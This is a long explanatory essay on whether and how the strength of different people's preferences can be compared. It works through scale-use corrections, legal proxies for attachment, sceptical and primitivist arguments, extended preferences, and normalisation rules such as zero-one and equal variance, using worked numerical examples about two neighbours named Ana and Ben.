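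Their correction estimates where a person centres her answers and how widely she spreads them. Only the spread matters for strength, because moving the centre leaves the gaps between answers unchanged. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate how dark the same two grey squares are. Ana says 4 and 6, and Ben says 2 and 8. Her ratings differ by 2 points and his by 6, so we might count each of her points as three of his. Ana's gap of 2 between the garden and the workshop then becomes 6 on Ben's scale. If Ben rates the workshop 8 and the garden 4, his gap of 4 is larger than Ana's raw gap but smaller than her corrected one.

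This assumes that Ana is as cautious with numbers when she rates her feelings as when she rates grey squares. Benjamin and colleagues partly address this by estimating a general pattern and patterns specific to particular aspects of well-being. A deeper difficulty is that we can't confirm that Ana and Ben have equally strong feelings about anything in the way we can confirm that they saw the same squares. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, nonetheless called the paper extraordinary. Another reviewer for The Unjournal, Kaiser, praised the innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

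Researchers also use anchoring descriptions, short accounts of an invented person that every respondent rates. Suppose they describe Carla, who has a steady job, few friends and a bad back. Ana rates Carla's life 7 and her own 6, while Ben rates Carla's life 4 and his own 5. Ben rates himself lower than Ana rates herself, but he thinks he is better off than Carla, while Ana thinks she is worse off. Correcting for their ratings of Carla therefore places Ben above Ana. This works only if they imagine the same Carla and apply the same standards to her as to themselves. Ana may expect more from her own life than from a stranger's, or think that having few friends is no great loss. Researchers also need at least two descriptions to tell how widely each person spreads their ratings across the scale.

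Time trade-off questions measure strength in years, a unit with a publicly defined length, instead of rating points. Health researchers ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with chronic back pain. If Ana answers eight, a year with back pain counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. She no longer has to decide what a 7 means. But her answer also depends on how she feels about the distant future, because someone who cares little about her last years will give them up readily. And if Ben also answers eight, the pain may still be worse for one of them, because comparing the value of years between people raises the same problem as comparing the value of walks.

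A person's use of a scale can also change over time. The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives a hypothetical example of someone who rates her life 5 before receiving help and 5.5 afterwards. Looking back, she rates her earlier life 3 by her present standards, which makes her gain 2.5 points instead of 0.5. But the larger figure relies on her memory, and people who are grateful for help may remember their earlier lives as worse than they were.

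### When people have reasons to exaggerate

Corrections for scale use assume that people are trying to answer honestly. If Ana and Ben know that the landlord will build whatever gets the higher rating, both have a reason to say 10, and grey squares won't reveal that either is exaggerating. Lewinsohn-Zamir observes that people tend to overstate how much they value something when they are competing for it or expect compensation for losing it, but to understate it when the answer will determine their taxes.

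She thinks the danger is smaller in surveys about public goods, because the costs and benefits are spread over so many people that each has little to gain from lying. Lying successfully also requires information about what others want. Vote budgets offer some protection too, since Ana can exaggerate her interest in one issue only by giving up votes on another. This protection disappears if the ballot contains only one issue.

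Legal scholars have proposed making people pay for exaggerating the value of property that the state might take. Suppose Ana's house would sell for £200,000 but she declares that it is worth £300,000 to her. If the state takes the house, she gets £300,000. Until then, she pays property tax on the declared value, which at a rate of 1 percent is £3,000 a year instead of £2,000. If she later sells the house for £200,000, she owes the £100,000 difference to the government or a charity.

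Lewinsohn-Zamir argues that this scheme brings back the problem of wealth. A poor owner who loves her house may be unable to afford the higher tax, or may declare too little because she fears the penalty. The scheme also charges people for their attachment, whereas ordinary buyers keep their consumer surplus. And it doesn't fully prevent lying, because an owner with no plans to sell can still have reason to overstate.

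### Strong preferences without a price

Lawmakers can identify circumstances in which people usually care a great deal and write them into a rule, instead of asking people how much they care. Lewinsohn-Zamir shows that many areas of law already use this method, although lawyers had not generally recognised that the areas had it in common.

One sign that a person values a thing above its market price is that she uses it herself instead of holding it for sale. Someone who offers her house for sale presumably thinks the market price is enough, but someone who lives in it and refuses to sell probably values it more. When Lewinsohn-Zamir wrote in 2009, Indiana paid owners 150 percent of market value when it took a home they lived in. Michigan paid at least 125 percent for a main residence, and Missouri paid 150 percent for property that had been in one family for fifty years or more. Owners didn't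 have to prove their attachment, so they had no reason to exaggerate it. But the rules overpay owners who were about to move anyway, and may still underpay those who are most attached to their homes.

Possession can also be a sign of how strongly someone wants to keep property. The law sometimes allows a person to use reasonable force to recover property that someone has just taken from her, but not property that she owns and hasn't been occupying. Lewinsohn-Zamir's explanation is that someone who comes home from the cinema to find an intruder wants him out much more urgently than the owner of an empty plot would.

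A third sign is that someone has little or none of a good. Bankruptcy law lets debtors keep some basic possessions, on the assumption that these matter more to someone who would otherwise have nothing than to her creditors. Some adoption agencies give priority to childless couples, for whom a first child may matter more than a third would to a couple with two. By this reasoning, the landlord might favour Ana if she has nowhere to grow plants and Ben already rents a bench in a workshop nearby. As with wealth, the argument assumes that the utility of each additional unit declines in a similar way for different people. A couple with two children could still want a third more than a childless couple wants a first.

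The law can also create a right that few people will bother to use unless they care strongly. Lewinsohn-Zamir imagines a house with a market price of $100,000 that its owner values at $200,000. The house secures a loan on which she still owes $20,000, and she has missed the repayment deadline. A right of redemption lets her keep the house by paying the debt late. An owner with no special attachment could let the house be sold and buy a similar one with her share of the proceeds and the $20,000. An owner who redeems the house shows that this particular one matters to her, and she doesn't have to pay for the extra $100,000 it is worth to her. But she still needs to find $20,000, so the method reduces the effect of wealth without eliminating it.

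Where general rules are too crude, officials can ask people for their reasons. Lewinsohn-Zamir does this when several of her students want the same seminar topic. Those who care most tend to explain themselves clearly, while others write something bland. Many countries have likewise asked conscientious objectors to military service to explain their beliefs to a panel. Denmark instead tested their sincerity through sacrifice, with a 1917 law that required twenty months of civilian service in place of six and a half months in the army. But a person who was simply afraid of fighting might also have accepted the longer term.

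Asking people for their reasons favours those who are articulate, and a good actor may persuade the panel. Lewinsohn-Zamir thinks that good actors are rare. In response to the worry that the educated have an advantage, she notes that groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses have successfully claimed exemption from military service without belonging to the upper or middle classes. She also concedes that signs of this kind can't show exactly how much stronger one person's preference is than another's. A court can often decide who may keep a house or leave the army without knowing this, but a government needs to know it to add up gains and losses across a population.

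## Whether strengths can be compared between people at all

If a court lets Ana keep her house because she cares about it more than her creditor does, it has compared the strength of two people's preferences. Every comparison so far has relied on an assumption, such as that a kilometre's walk is equally hard for both neighbours, or that people who rate grey squares cautiously also rate their feelings cautiously. To defend any such assumption, we need to know what, if anything, would make it true that one person's preference is stronger than another's.

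In everyday life, people compare the strength of their preferences without much trouble. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey about two children who have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and has no strong feelings about the chowder. They agree to open the chowder because both are convinced that Adam's preference is stronger. Rossi points out that their agreement shows only what they believe. They might both be wrong, or there might be no fact about whose preference is stronger.

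### What observation leaves open

Lionel Robbins thought that people can look into their own minds but have no way to measure what goes on in anyone else's. In 1932 he wrote, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). The economist William Stanley Jevons had already explained why better instruments might not help. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, he wrote, but if the difference were the same in all directions, nobody could ever discover it.

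Suppose Ana and Ben make the same choices and accept the same gambles, and their hearts speed up equally when they get what they want. Their preferences may be equally strong, or all of Ben's may be a thousand times stronger while his heart responds a thousandth as much to each unit. In the second case, a gain of 5 units for Ana and a gain of 5,000 for Ben would both add ten beats a minute. The same problem arises with facial expressions, words and brain scans, because someone who believes in the thousandfold difference can always assume a weaker link between what Ben feels and what he shows.

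List distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent with the claim but fits a rival claim equally well. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes it or its rival correct. List argues that even unrealistically rich evidence underdetermines comparisons between people. That alone doesn't make them indeterminate. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work List draws on, held that observation underdetermines physics too, but he didn't conclude that there are no physical facts.

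The fact that Ana's satisfaction and Ben's belong to different people doesn't show that the two have no common measure. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with a remark by Jeremy Bentham that seems to support the radical conclusion that such comparisons are impossible. Bentham wrote that we might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's, but apples and pears do have a combined weight.

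The radical conclusion is also hard to believe. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who gives $5 to a charity, which provides a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He loses far less than the child can expect to gain, which is why he gives. Most people are more confident of this comparison than of any general principle about what observation can establish.

If we deny all comparisons between people, Arrow's impossibility theorem also still applies. List reports that we can escape it by comparing only units, only levels, or only whether each person is above, at or below a shared zero line, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

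### Places in a ranking

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a different kind of scepticism in 1995. His target was the preference-satisfaction view, which holds that a person's welfare consists in the world being as that person prefers. On this view, comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's means comparing how fully the world matches each person's preferences, regardless of how they feel about it. Hausman takes literally the claim that utility only represents preference, so a utility number records only where an option stands in a person's ranking.

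If we have only people's rankings, first and last places are easy to compare across people. When the landlord builds the workshop, Ben gets his first choice and Ana gets her last, so his preferences are better satisfied than hers. But both rank the shed in between, and Hausman argues that an intermediate place in one person's ranking is neither higher nor lower than an intermediate place in another's.

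Counting options does not solve this problem, because the count depends on how the options are divided. The shed is second of three on Ana's list, in the middle. If the landlord splits "garden" into a rose garden, a vegetable garden and a lawn, and she prefers all three to the shed, the shed drops to fourth of five, though neither the shed nor her wishes have changed. Once the list includes gambles, there are infinitely many options above the shed and infinitely many below it. Hausman adds that even a successful count would be morally irrelevant, because it would depend on incidental matters such as how many alternatives each person can imagine.

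Cardinal utilities don't automatically let us compare strengths of preference between people. On the courtyard list, the shed is three-quarters of the way up Ana's scale and a third of the way up Ben's. But the list covers only a tiny part of what they have preferences about. If there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for them, the shed is infinitely far from both ends of each person's scale. If there are limits, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1.

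He thinks morality can't do without comparisons between people, but that the ones the zero-one rule produces are unacceptable, so he rejects the preference-satisfaction view. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that his arguments for the rule fail. She adds that requiring every theory of welfare to yield ethically acceptable comparisons threatens other plausible theories as well.

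One could also reject Hausman's starting point. The finishing order of a race doesn't include the runners' times, but the runners still had times. Similarly, Ana's preferences may have strengths that her ranking doesn't record. Greaves and Lederman call a view primitivist if it holds that there are basic facts about how much people want things, which we can compare between people and which don't follow from anyone's ranking. In support, they note that we ordinarily say one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does.

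If facts about whose preference is stronger are basic, as the primitivist holds, then Hausman has shown that rankings don't contain these facts, but not that there are none. However, primitivism doesn't explain how to find them, and Greaves and Lederman acknowledge that philosophers have hardly explored the view.

### Likeness as evidence

Ana has never felt Ben's thirst, but she is sure he gets thirsty because his body is like hers and, when he goes without water, he licks his lips and drinks as she does. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, connects comparisons of well-being with this problem of how we can know about other minds. If likeness is good evidence that Ben feels thirst, it should also be some evidence of how strong his thirst is. The economist Ng (1997) would use choices alone where they are sufficient,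 since they are more objective than feelings, but he thinks economists shouldn't avoid comparing feelings when a question requires it.

A single well-supported judgement of equal strength can support many other comparisons. Suppose a broken lift traps Ana and Ben for a day without water. They are similar in age, size and health, and both say they are desperate for a drink, so we assume they want water equally. Both also want to phone home. Ana finds a drink for certain as good as an even chance of making the call, while Ben finds it as good as a one-in-four chance. If we give the strength of each person's wish for water the value 1, and attitudes to risk play no part, the calculation is as follows:

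- Ana: 1/2 × call = 1, so she wants the call 2 times as much as water.
- Ben: 1/4 × call = 1, so he wants the call 4 times as much as water.

Ben therefore wants the call twice as much as Ana does. The same unit applies to anything else they can compare with water. If Ana wants the garden a tenth as much as she wanted water in the lift, and Ben wants the workshop a twentieth as much as he wanted water, her preference is twice as strong as his.

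The first assumption needn't be exact. If Ben wants water *r* times as much as Ana does, he wants the call 4*r*/2 = 2*r* times as much as she does. He therefore wants the call more as long as *r* is above 1/2, which is easy to believe for two people so similar, in the same lift.

Jevons questioned this kind of assumption. If all of Ben's preferences were a thousand times stronger than Ana's, he would still want the call four times as much as water, and everything we observed in the lift would be the same. We set this possibility aside because nothing else about Ben suggests it, and a thousandfold difference between two similar nervous systems would need an explanation.

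Rossi doubts that this reasoning reveals a fact about strength. He uses the name "Harsanyi's principle", after the economist John Harsanyi, for the assumption that people who are alike in all relevant or observable respects have equally strong preferences. He then compares three theories about two people who behave identically. An optimist holds that their preferences are equally strong, a sceptic holds that they differ in strength, and a neutral theorist takes no position. The optimist's theory is simpler than the sceptic's, but the neutral theory may be simpler still, and it explains each person's behaviour just as well. Ben gives up the drink because he wants the call more, and how strong his wish is compared with Ana's has no effect on what he does.

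The last point is true, but it also applies to height. Ana can reach the top shelf because she is 180 cm tall, not because she is taller than Ben. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether she is taller. If each preference has a strength that helps to cause behaviour, as Rossi grants, and strength is the same kind of property in both people, the comparison follows from the two strengths. Rossi's doubt has more force if the only strengths that cause anything are relative ones, such as a preference's share of a person's attention. Two people's preferences could have equal shares even if there were no fact about whose total attention is larger.

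The choice of water as the thing both neighbours are assumed to want equally also matters. Suppose they are hungry as well, and that Ana wants food half as much as water, while Ben wants both equally. If we assumed instead that they want food equally, Ana would want water twice as much as Ben does.

| Assumed equal | Ana's wish for the call | Ben's wish for the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 × water | 4 × water | Ben's is twice as strong |
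| Food | 4 × food | 4 × food | Equally strong |

The two assumptions can't both be right. If they want water equally, Ben wants food twice as much as Ana does. Testing several basic needs would show how much the answers differ, and we could discount any need where we know of a relevant difference, such as one person having eaten a large breakfast. If ten needs gave roughly the same result, most individual quirks would be unlikely to explain it. But an overall difference in sensitivity would affect all ten alike, so the tests couldn't detect it.

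Sometimes we have other evidence of an overall difference. If we know Ana has taken the feeling-dulling drug from the earlier example, we shouldn't assume she wants water as much as Ben does, because the drug has removed a relevant similarity between them.

Equal feelings can also produce different reactions. Ben may sit quietly in the lift because his family disapproved of complaining, while Ana, who is equally thirsty, groans. An observer who assumes that everyone shows thirst the same way will underestimate Ben's. Knowing about Ben's upbringing helps, but to correct for it precisely, the observer would need to know how strongly quiet people feel, which is what the observer was trying to infer.

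There may be no suitable starting point for comparing very different beings. A bee that has gone without water seeks it out, as a person does, but their nervous systems are so different that assuming both want water equally would assume what we are trying to find out.

People may assume, without noticing, that other minds work like their own. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that people compare the strength of others' preferences by simulation, which means imagining themselves in another person's situation and seeing how they respond. Rossi, in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, examines Goldman's further claim that simulation is reliable. It could hardly be reliable if the two minds responded very differently to the same situation. We can check directly whether a simulation correctly predicts what Ben will do, but we can't check as directly whether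 it gets the strength of his preference right.

### Comparison as part of understanding someone

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people compare someone's preferences with their own in the course of working out what that person wants, not as a later step. Suppose Ben runs into the rain to throw a sheet over his timber. Ana understands this by assuming that he is broadly like her. He believes that rain damages timber, he would rather have sound timber than rotten, and he acts on his stronger preferences. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Without it, Ana couldn't tell what Ben was doing or why. In Davidson's view, she has to use her own beliefs and values as a standard, so she has already compared Ben's preferences with hers by the time she understands him.

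According to Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024), Weintraub objected in 1998 that understanding someone requires less than this. Ana has to suppose that Ben wants dry timber more than dry clothes, but she doesn't have to suppose anything about whether he wants dry timber more than she would. On Weintraub's account, interpreting people requires us at most to give everyone's utilities the same range. Ana can put both Ben's utilities and her own on a scale from 0 to 1 without learning whether a tenth of his range is as much as a tenth of hers.

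Rossi's 2006 paper adds that even if everyone compared the strengths of different people's preferences, charity couldn't establish that those strengths are comparable. Charity requires only that most of the beliefs Ana and Ben share be true, so they could be right about rain, timber and many other things and still be wrong to believe that their preferences have comparable strengths.

However, Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that a reformulated version of Davidson's argument has some force against sceptics. As Gandjour explains it, the new version relies on a principle of similarity. When we interpret other people, we have to believe that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour infers that this includes preferences of the same strength. The argument is modest because it concerns what we must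 believe and leaves open whether the belief is true. Still, if it works, sceptics rely on the kind of belief they claim to reject whenever they explain other people's behaviour.

Gandjour objects that people's circumstances usually differ. He argues that the principle then yields only ratios, such as how much more Ana wants the garden than the shed, while a utilitarian needs to know whether Ana's gain makes up for Ben's loss. The lift example suggests a partial answer. One circumstance that Ana and Ben share can fix a common unit, and the ratios then extend that unit to the garden and the workshop. This works only if Ana and Ben are similar enough in the lift, and establishing that requires evidence about them as well as a principle about interpretation.

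### Comparing without a fact to discover

Even if no fact settles whose preference is stronger, there may be a reasonable way to decide. List and Rossi both distinguish empirically meaningful comparisons, which the evidence determines, from possible comparisons, which have some basis, such as a convention or a moral principle. If Robbins's argument succeeds, it rules out only the first kind.

List takes Quine's account of translation as his model. A speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, "undetached rabbit part" would also fit everything the speaker ever does. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. People still translate successfully because they follow long-standing conventions about which dictionary to use.

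List suggests that we can choose between rival comparisons of strength in a similar way. We could stipulate a fixed connection between utility and something observable, for instance that equal changes in brain activity always count as equal changes in utility. Or we could give certain states the same moral significance for everyone, such as by treating a day without water as equally bad for any two people. The calculation in the lift would stay the same, but its first line would express a decision to treat people alike instead of a guess about their minds.

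Rossi suggests several things that people like Adam and Eve might really be doing. They may accept a comparison because it leads to a fair result. They may be comparing reasons, and think that disgust is a better reason to avoid a soup than moderate fondness is to choose one. Or they may believe they are comparing how much they care when they are following a bargaining rule that requires no comparison.

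These explanations show how people can reach agreement without a fact about strength, but they change what the agreement means. Suppose the landlord builds the garden because Ana wants it more, and it is correct to say she wants it more because building the garden is fair. Then her stronger preference can't be his reason for thinking the garden is fair. A convention chosen before anyone knows whom it will favour avoids this circularity. But Ben can then ask why he should lose because of a convention, and "because she cares more" is no longer an independent answer.

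### Imagining being someone else

Arrow and Harsanyi tried to base comparisons on preferences themselves, using what are called extended preferences. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being someone else in a different situation. For example, a landlord might prefer being Ana, with her tastes and her garden, to being Ben, with his tastes and his workshop. Harsanyi described the method as imagining ourselves "in the shoes of another person", including that person's education, values and psychological make-up.

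If the landlord also has preferences over gambles between such lives, the usual method gives him one utility function that covers both tenants.

| | Garden | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Being Ben | 5 | 7 |

By his standard, Ana's preference has a strength of 10 − 4 = 6 and Ben's 7 − 5 = 2, so hers is three times as strong. He would therefore rather have an equal chance of being Ana or Ben in a building with a garden, which averages 7.5, than in one with a workshop, which averages 5.5.

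It isn't obvious that the landlord can have such preferences. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Plausibly, nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC. If so, the method requires Sue to have a preference between two lives she couldn't have lived. Leaving out of the comparison any features she couldn't have had may also leave out things that matter to how well the lives go.

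Greaves and Lederman reply that the difficulty comes from describing the options badly. The philosopher John Perry noticed that somebody in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that it was him. When he realised, he learned something about his own place in the world. Extended preferences likewise concern which place in the world is one's own. Sue only has to rank occupying Cleopatra's place above or below occupying Shakespeare's, which she can do without imagining a world in which Sue Dean is identical to Cleopatra.

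Adler considers a reply of this kind and objects that someone who knows who she is can treat such a scenario only as fiction, and that people often prefer dramatic lives to contented ones in fiction. But Greaves and Lederman point out that people often have real preferences about things they know to be false. For example, a sick woman who knows she won't recover still prefers to be well.

A second problem is that, even if Sue could imagine any life perfectly, she might prefer one for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. In Adler's example, a spectator who thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes punishment, even though prison makes the first life worse.

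Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for someone. To compare two situations for Ana, the landlord asks which he would want if he cared only about her. He can't compare Ana with Ben this way, because he can't care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time. In that case, Adler asks him to judge directly which of the two is better off.

This avoids both problems, but Greaves and Lederman argue that it abandons the original project. A judgement that Ana is better off than Ben is a belief, and the aim was to use only preferences to explain what makes such beliefs true. Hausman makes a related point about the earlier versions. If the landlord prefers being Ana because he thinks she is better off, his belief explains his preference, so the preference can't be what makes the belief true. Adler's method may still be a sensible way to make comparisons for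 someone who already has another account of what the comparisons are about.

### Whether everyone would give the same answer

By the landlord's numbers, Ana's preference is three times as strong as Ben's. Suppose his sister assigns 8 to being Ana with the garden and 6 to being Ana with the workshop, but 2 to being Ben with the garden and 9 to being Ben with the workshop. By her standard, Ana's preference has a strength of 2 and Ben's has a strength of 7. If everyone had the same extended preferences, there would be a single standard, and a conflict like this would mean someone had made a mistake. But if informed and reasonable people have different extended preferences, each person has their own standard, and we don't yet have a way to choose between them.

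Arrow and Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences are fundamentally the same. Harsanyi reasoned that differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing. If one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, our descriptions of those lives have left out these causes. Once we include them, he thought, both people would rank the lives the same way.

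Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example from John Broome. Olga, who values understanding more than money, prefers being an academic who loves academic work to being a banker who loves high earnings. Neil, who values money more, prefers the reverse. Adding to each description how the academic or the banker came to have those tastes doesn't remove the disagreement, because Olga's and Neil's own upbringings still shape how they rank the fuller descriptions.

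If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one standard, which raises difficulties like those in Arrow's theorem. Greaves and Lederman identify a further problem that arises even if a reasonable method of combining them exists. People can disagree about what is good for each other. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer weekends on their hobbies to weekends with friends, but each thinks the other's hobby is a waste of time. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be either neighbour with friends than the other neighbour at a hobby. Two principles then conflict:

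- **Each person's own preferences count.** Ana is better off gardening than with friends, and Ben is better off in his workshop than with friends.
- **Unanimous preferences count.** Ana with friends is better off than Ben in his workshop, and Ben with friends is better off than Ana gardening.

Together they imply that Ana is better off gardening than with friends, that Ana with friends is better off than Ben in his workshop, that Ben is better off in his workshop than with friends, and that Ben with friends is better off than Ana gardening. This ranking is circular, so it can't describe who is better off.

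The obvious way out is to require everyone to accept Ana's ranking of situations in which they are Ana. Harsanyi did so, on the grounds that nobody else should define her interests. But the landlord can respect Ana's right to spend her weekends as she likes and still prefer that, if he were Ana, he would see more of her friends. Greaves and Lederman find nothing irrational or uninformed in this, so they leave defenders of extended preferences with three options:

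1. Allow such disagreements. The resulting theory can then contradict the preference-satisfaction view that it was meant to rescue.
2. Require rational people's preferences to respect the facts about who is better off, but otherwise let them differ. Whenever two rational people disagree about a pair of lives, there can then be no fact about which is better. A single person who regards education as a curse would be enough to prevent an educated life from being better than an otherwise identical one.
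3. Require all rational, informed people to agree completely. What each person would ideally prefer then depends on what everyone else would ideally prefer. The account also becomes circular, because a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer better lives.

Greaves and Lederman find all three unacceptable. They advise defenders of the preference-satisfaction view to base comparisons instead on the structure of each person's ranking, which is open to Hausman's objections, or on the primitivist's basic facts about strength. Hedonists, who identify welfare with pleasure, can also compare people by the similarity of their brain states, but they still have to assume that similar brain states involve equal amounts of pleasure.

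## Putting different people on one scale

Even if there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, a landlord who wants to add up the strengths of his tenants' preferences has to choose a unit for each tenant's utility scale. A normalisation is a fixed procedure for choosing these units. Most normalisations use only the structure of each person's own preferences. They take a quantity such as the utility gap between her best and worst options and make it the same size for everybody.

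Suppose the landlord has four plans for the courtyard, W, X, Y and Z, and has used gambles to find these utilities.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ana wants W and hardly cares which of the other plans she gets. Ben likes X and Y equally, and prefers both to W and Z. The landlord can multiply Ana's numbers by any positive number *a* and Ben's by any positive number *b* without misrepresenting their preferences. The totals are then *a* for W, 0.05*a* + *b* for X, *b* for Y and 0 for Z. Y's total is always slightly less than X's, so only W or X can win. Choosing a rule for putting Ana and Ben on one scale means choosing the ratio *b*/*a*, and X wins if that ratio is greater than 0.95.

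### The same numbers under different rules

Both rows already run from 0 to 1, as the zero-one rule requires, so *a* and *b* are both 1. X wins with a total of 1.05, against 1 for W.

Equal variance looks at how widely a person's utilities spread around their average:

1. Find the average. Ana's is 1.05/4 = 0.2625 and Ben's is 2/4 = 0.5.
2. Square each utility's distance from the average, and average the squares. This is the variance. Ana's is (0.7375² + 0.2125² + 0.2625² + 0.2625²)/4 = 0.1817, and Ben's is 0.25.
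3. Take the square root, which is the standard deviation. Ana's is 0.426 and Ben's is 0.5.
4. Divide each person's utilities by it, so that *a* = 1/0.426 = 2.35 and *b* = 1/0.5 = 2.

W now wins with 2.35, against 0.05 × 2.35 + 2 = 2.12 for X.

A third rule equalises the distance from each person's average to their best option. This distance is 1 − 0.2625 = 0.7375 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so *a* = 1.36 and *b* = 2. X wins again, by 2.07 to 1.36.

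The rules disagree because Ana rates one plan far above the others, which she rates about equally. Her utilities therefore vary less than Ben's, so the variance rule enlarges her numbers more than his. But her average is far below her best option, so the mean-to-best rule enlarges her numbers less than his.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, quote Sen's 1970 objection that other systems are just as symmetrical as the zero-one rule. His example sets each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1. When everyone faces the same number of options, this system gives each person the same distance between the utility of their worst option and their average utility.

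| What the rule makes equal | *b*/*a* | Total for W | Total for X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (zero-one) | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | X |
| Variance | 0.853 | 2.35 | 2.12 | W |
| Average to best | 1.475 | 1.36 | 2.07 | X |
| Worst to average | 0.525 | 3.81 | 2.19 | W |

### The case for best and worst

Hausman argues that only the zero-one rule fits the preference-satisfaction view, and his argument doesn't rely on fairness. Vasco Grilo posted a summary of the article in 2026, and Hausman called the summary accurate. According to it, there are two reasons. The first is that if Ana and Ben are both at the very bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfaction, so Ana can't have less than Ben. The second is that anyone who insists her bottom is lower than his must mean something else by welfare.

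The other reason is that a person's welfare could otherwise fall without their preferences being any less satisfied. Suppose Ben, at the bottom of his ranking, were better off than Ana at the bottom of hers. If his preferences then changed to match hers exactly and he was still at the bottom, he and Ana would have to be equally badly off. His welfare would have fallen, even though he was at the bottom of his own ranking both before and after the change.

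Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the landlord's four plans. Suppose the garden is the best thing Ana has ever imagined, at 1, and she then reads about an estate that is twice as far above her worst option. The estate is now at 1 and the garden drops to 0.5, so her preference for the garden counts half as much, though she wants it as much as before. Hausman accepts that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off under the rule. He takes this to count against the preference-satisfaction view, not against the rule.

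The argument is hard to reject for someone who thinks a preference is only a place in a ranking. A primitivist can reply that two people at the bottom of their rankings may differ in how much they wanted what they didn't get. If so, the rule follows from Hausman's literal reading of the preference-satisfaction view, but we can't use it to determine whether Ana or Ben cares more.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, use the same scale and present it openly as a moral judgement. They measure the strength of a person's preference as a difference in the chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst. Ana finds X as good as a 5 percent chance of her best plan, W, and a 95 percent chance of her worst, so her preference for W over X has a strength of 0.95. If two people have opposing preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, Karni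 and Weymark require the group to be indifferent too. They also impose Harsanyi's conditions, that the group follow expected utility theory and respect unanimous preferences. The group can meet all these requirements only by ranking options by the sum of people's zero-one utilities. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not".

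Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from weaker versions of Arrow's conditions. They drop his requirement that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose the landlord adds a plan V, which does nothing for Ana and is as far below W for Ben as X is above it. Ben's utilities become 0.5 for W and Z, 1 for X and Y, and 0 for V. W now beats X by 1.5 to 1.05, although nobody wants V and nobody has changed their mind about W or X.

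### Giving everyone an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend equal variance. They write mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but the same mathematics applies to comparing people. Their standard is that each theory, or each person, should have an equal say in what happens.

They object to the zero-one rule because it ignores everything between the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a theory that forbids all lying. The rule gives both theories the same range, so a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in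 the ban were only 0.000001 percent. Applied to people, the rule similarly favours someone who sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable over someone with a few extreme hopes and fears and milder preferences about the rest.

Mean-to-best fails a different test because it can give someone more influence for dreading a plan than for longing for it. Suppose Ana dreads W as much as she now wants it, so that her utilities are 0, 0.95, 1 and 1. Her best option is then only 0.2625 above her average, so the rule multiplies her utilities by 3.81 instead of 1.36, giving her nearly three times as much influence. The zero-one rule and equal variance treat the two cases alike.

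Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. One starts from the fact that a person who finds all the options equally good doesn't affect which option has the highest total utility. We might therefore measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from being equal. With two options, we can plot any utility function as a point on a graph, with one option's utility on each axis. The functions that give both options the same utility form a diagonal line, and a person's say is the distance from her point to that line.

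With four plans the graph would need four dimensions, but the calculation is similar. The set of equal utilities closest to Ana's is 0.2625 for every plan. Her distance from it is the square root of 0.7375² + 0.2125² + 0.2625² + 0.2625², or 0.853. The closest set to Ben's is 0.5 for every plan, and his distance from it is 1. The distances are equal when *b*/*a* is 0.853, the same ratio as under equal variance. The two rules always agree, because for a given number of options this distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

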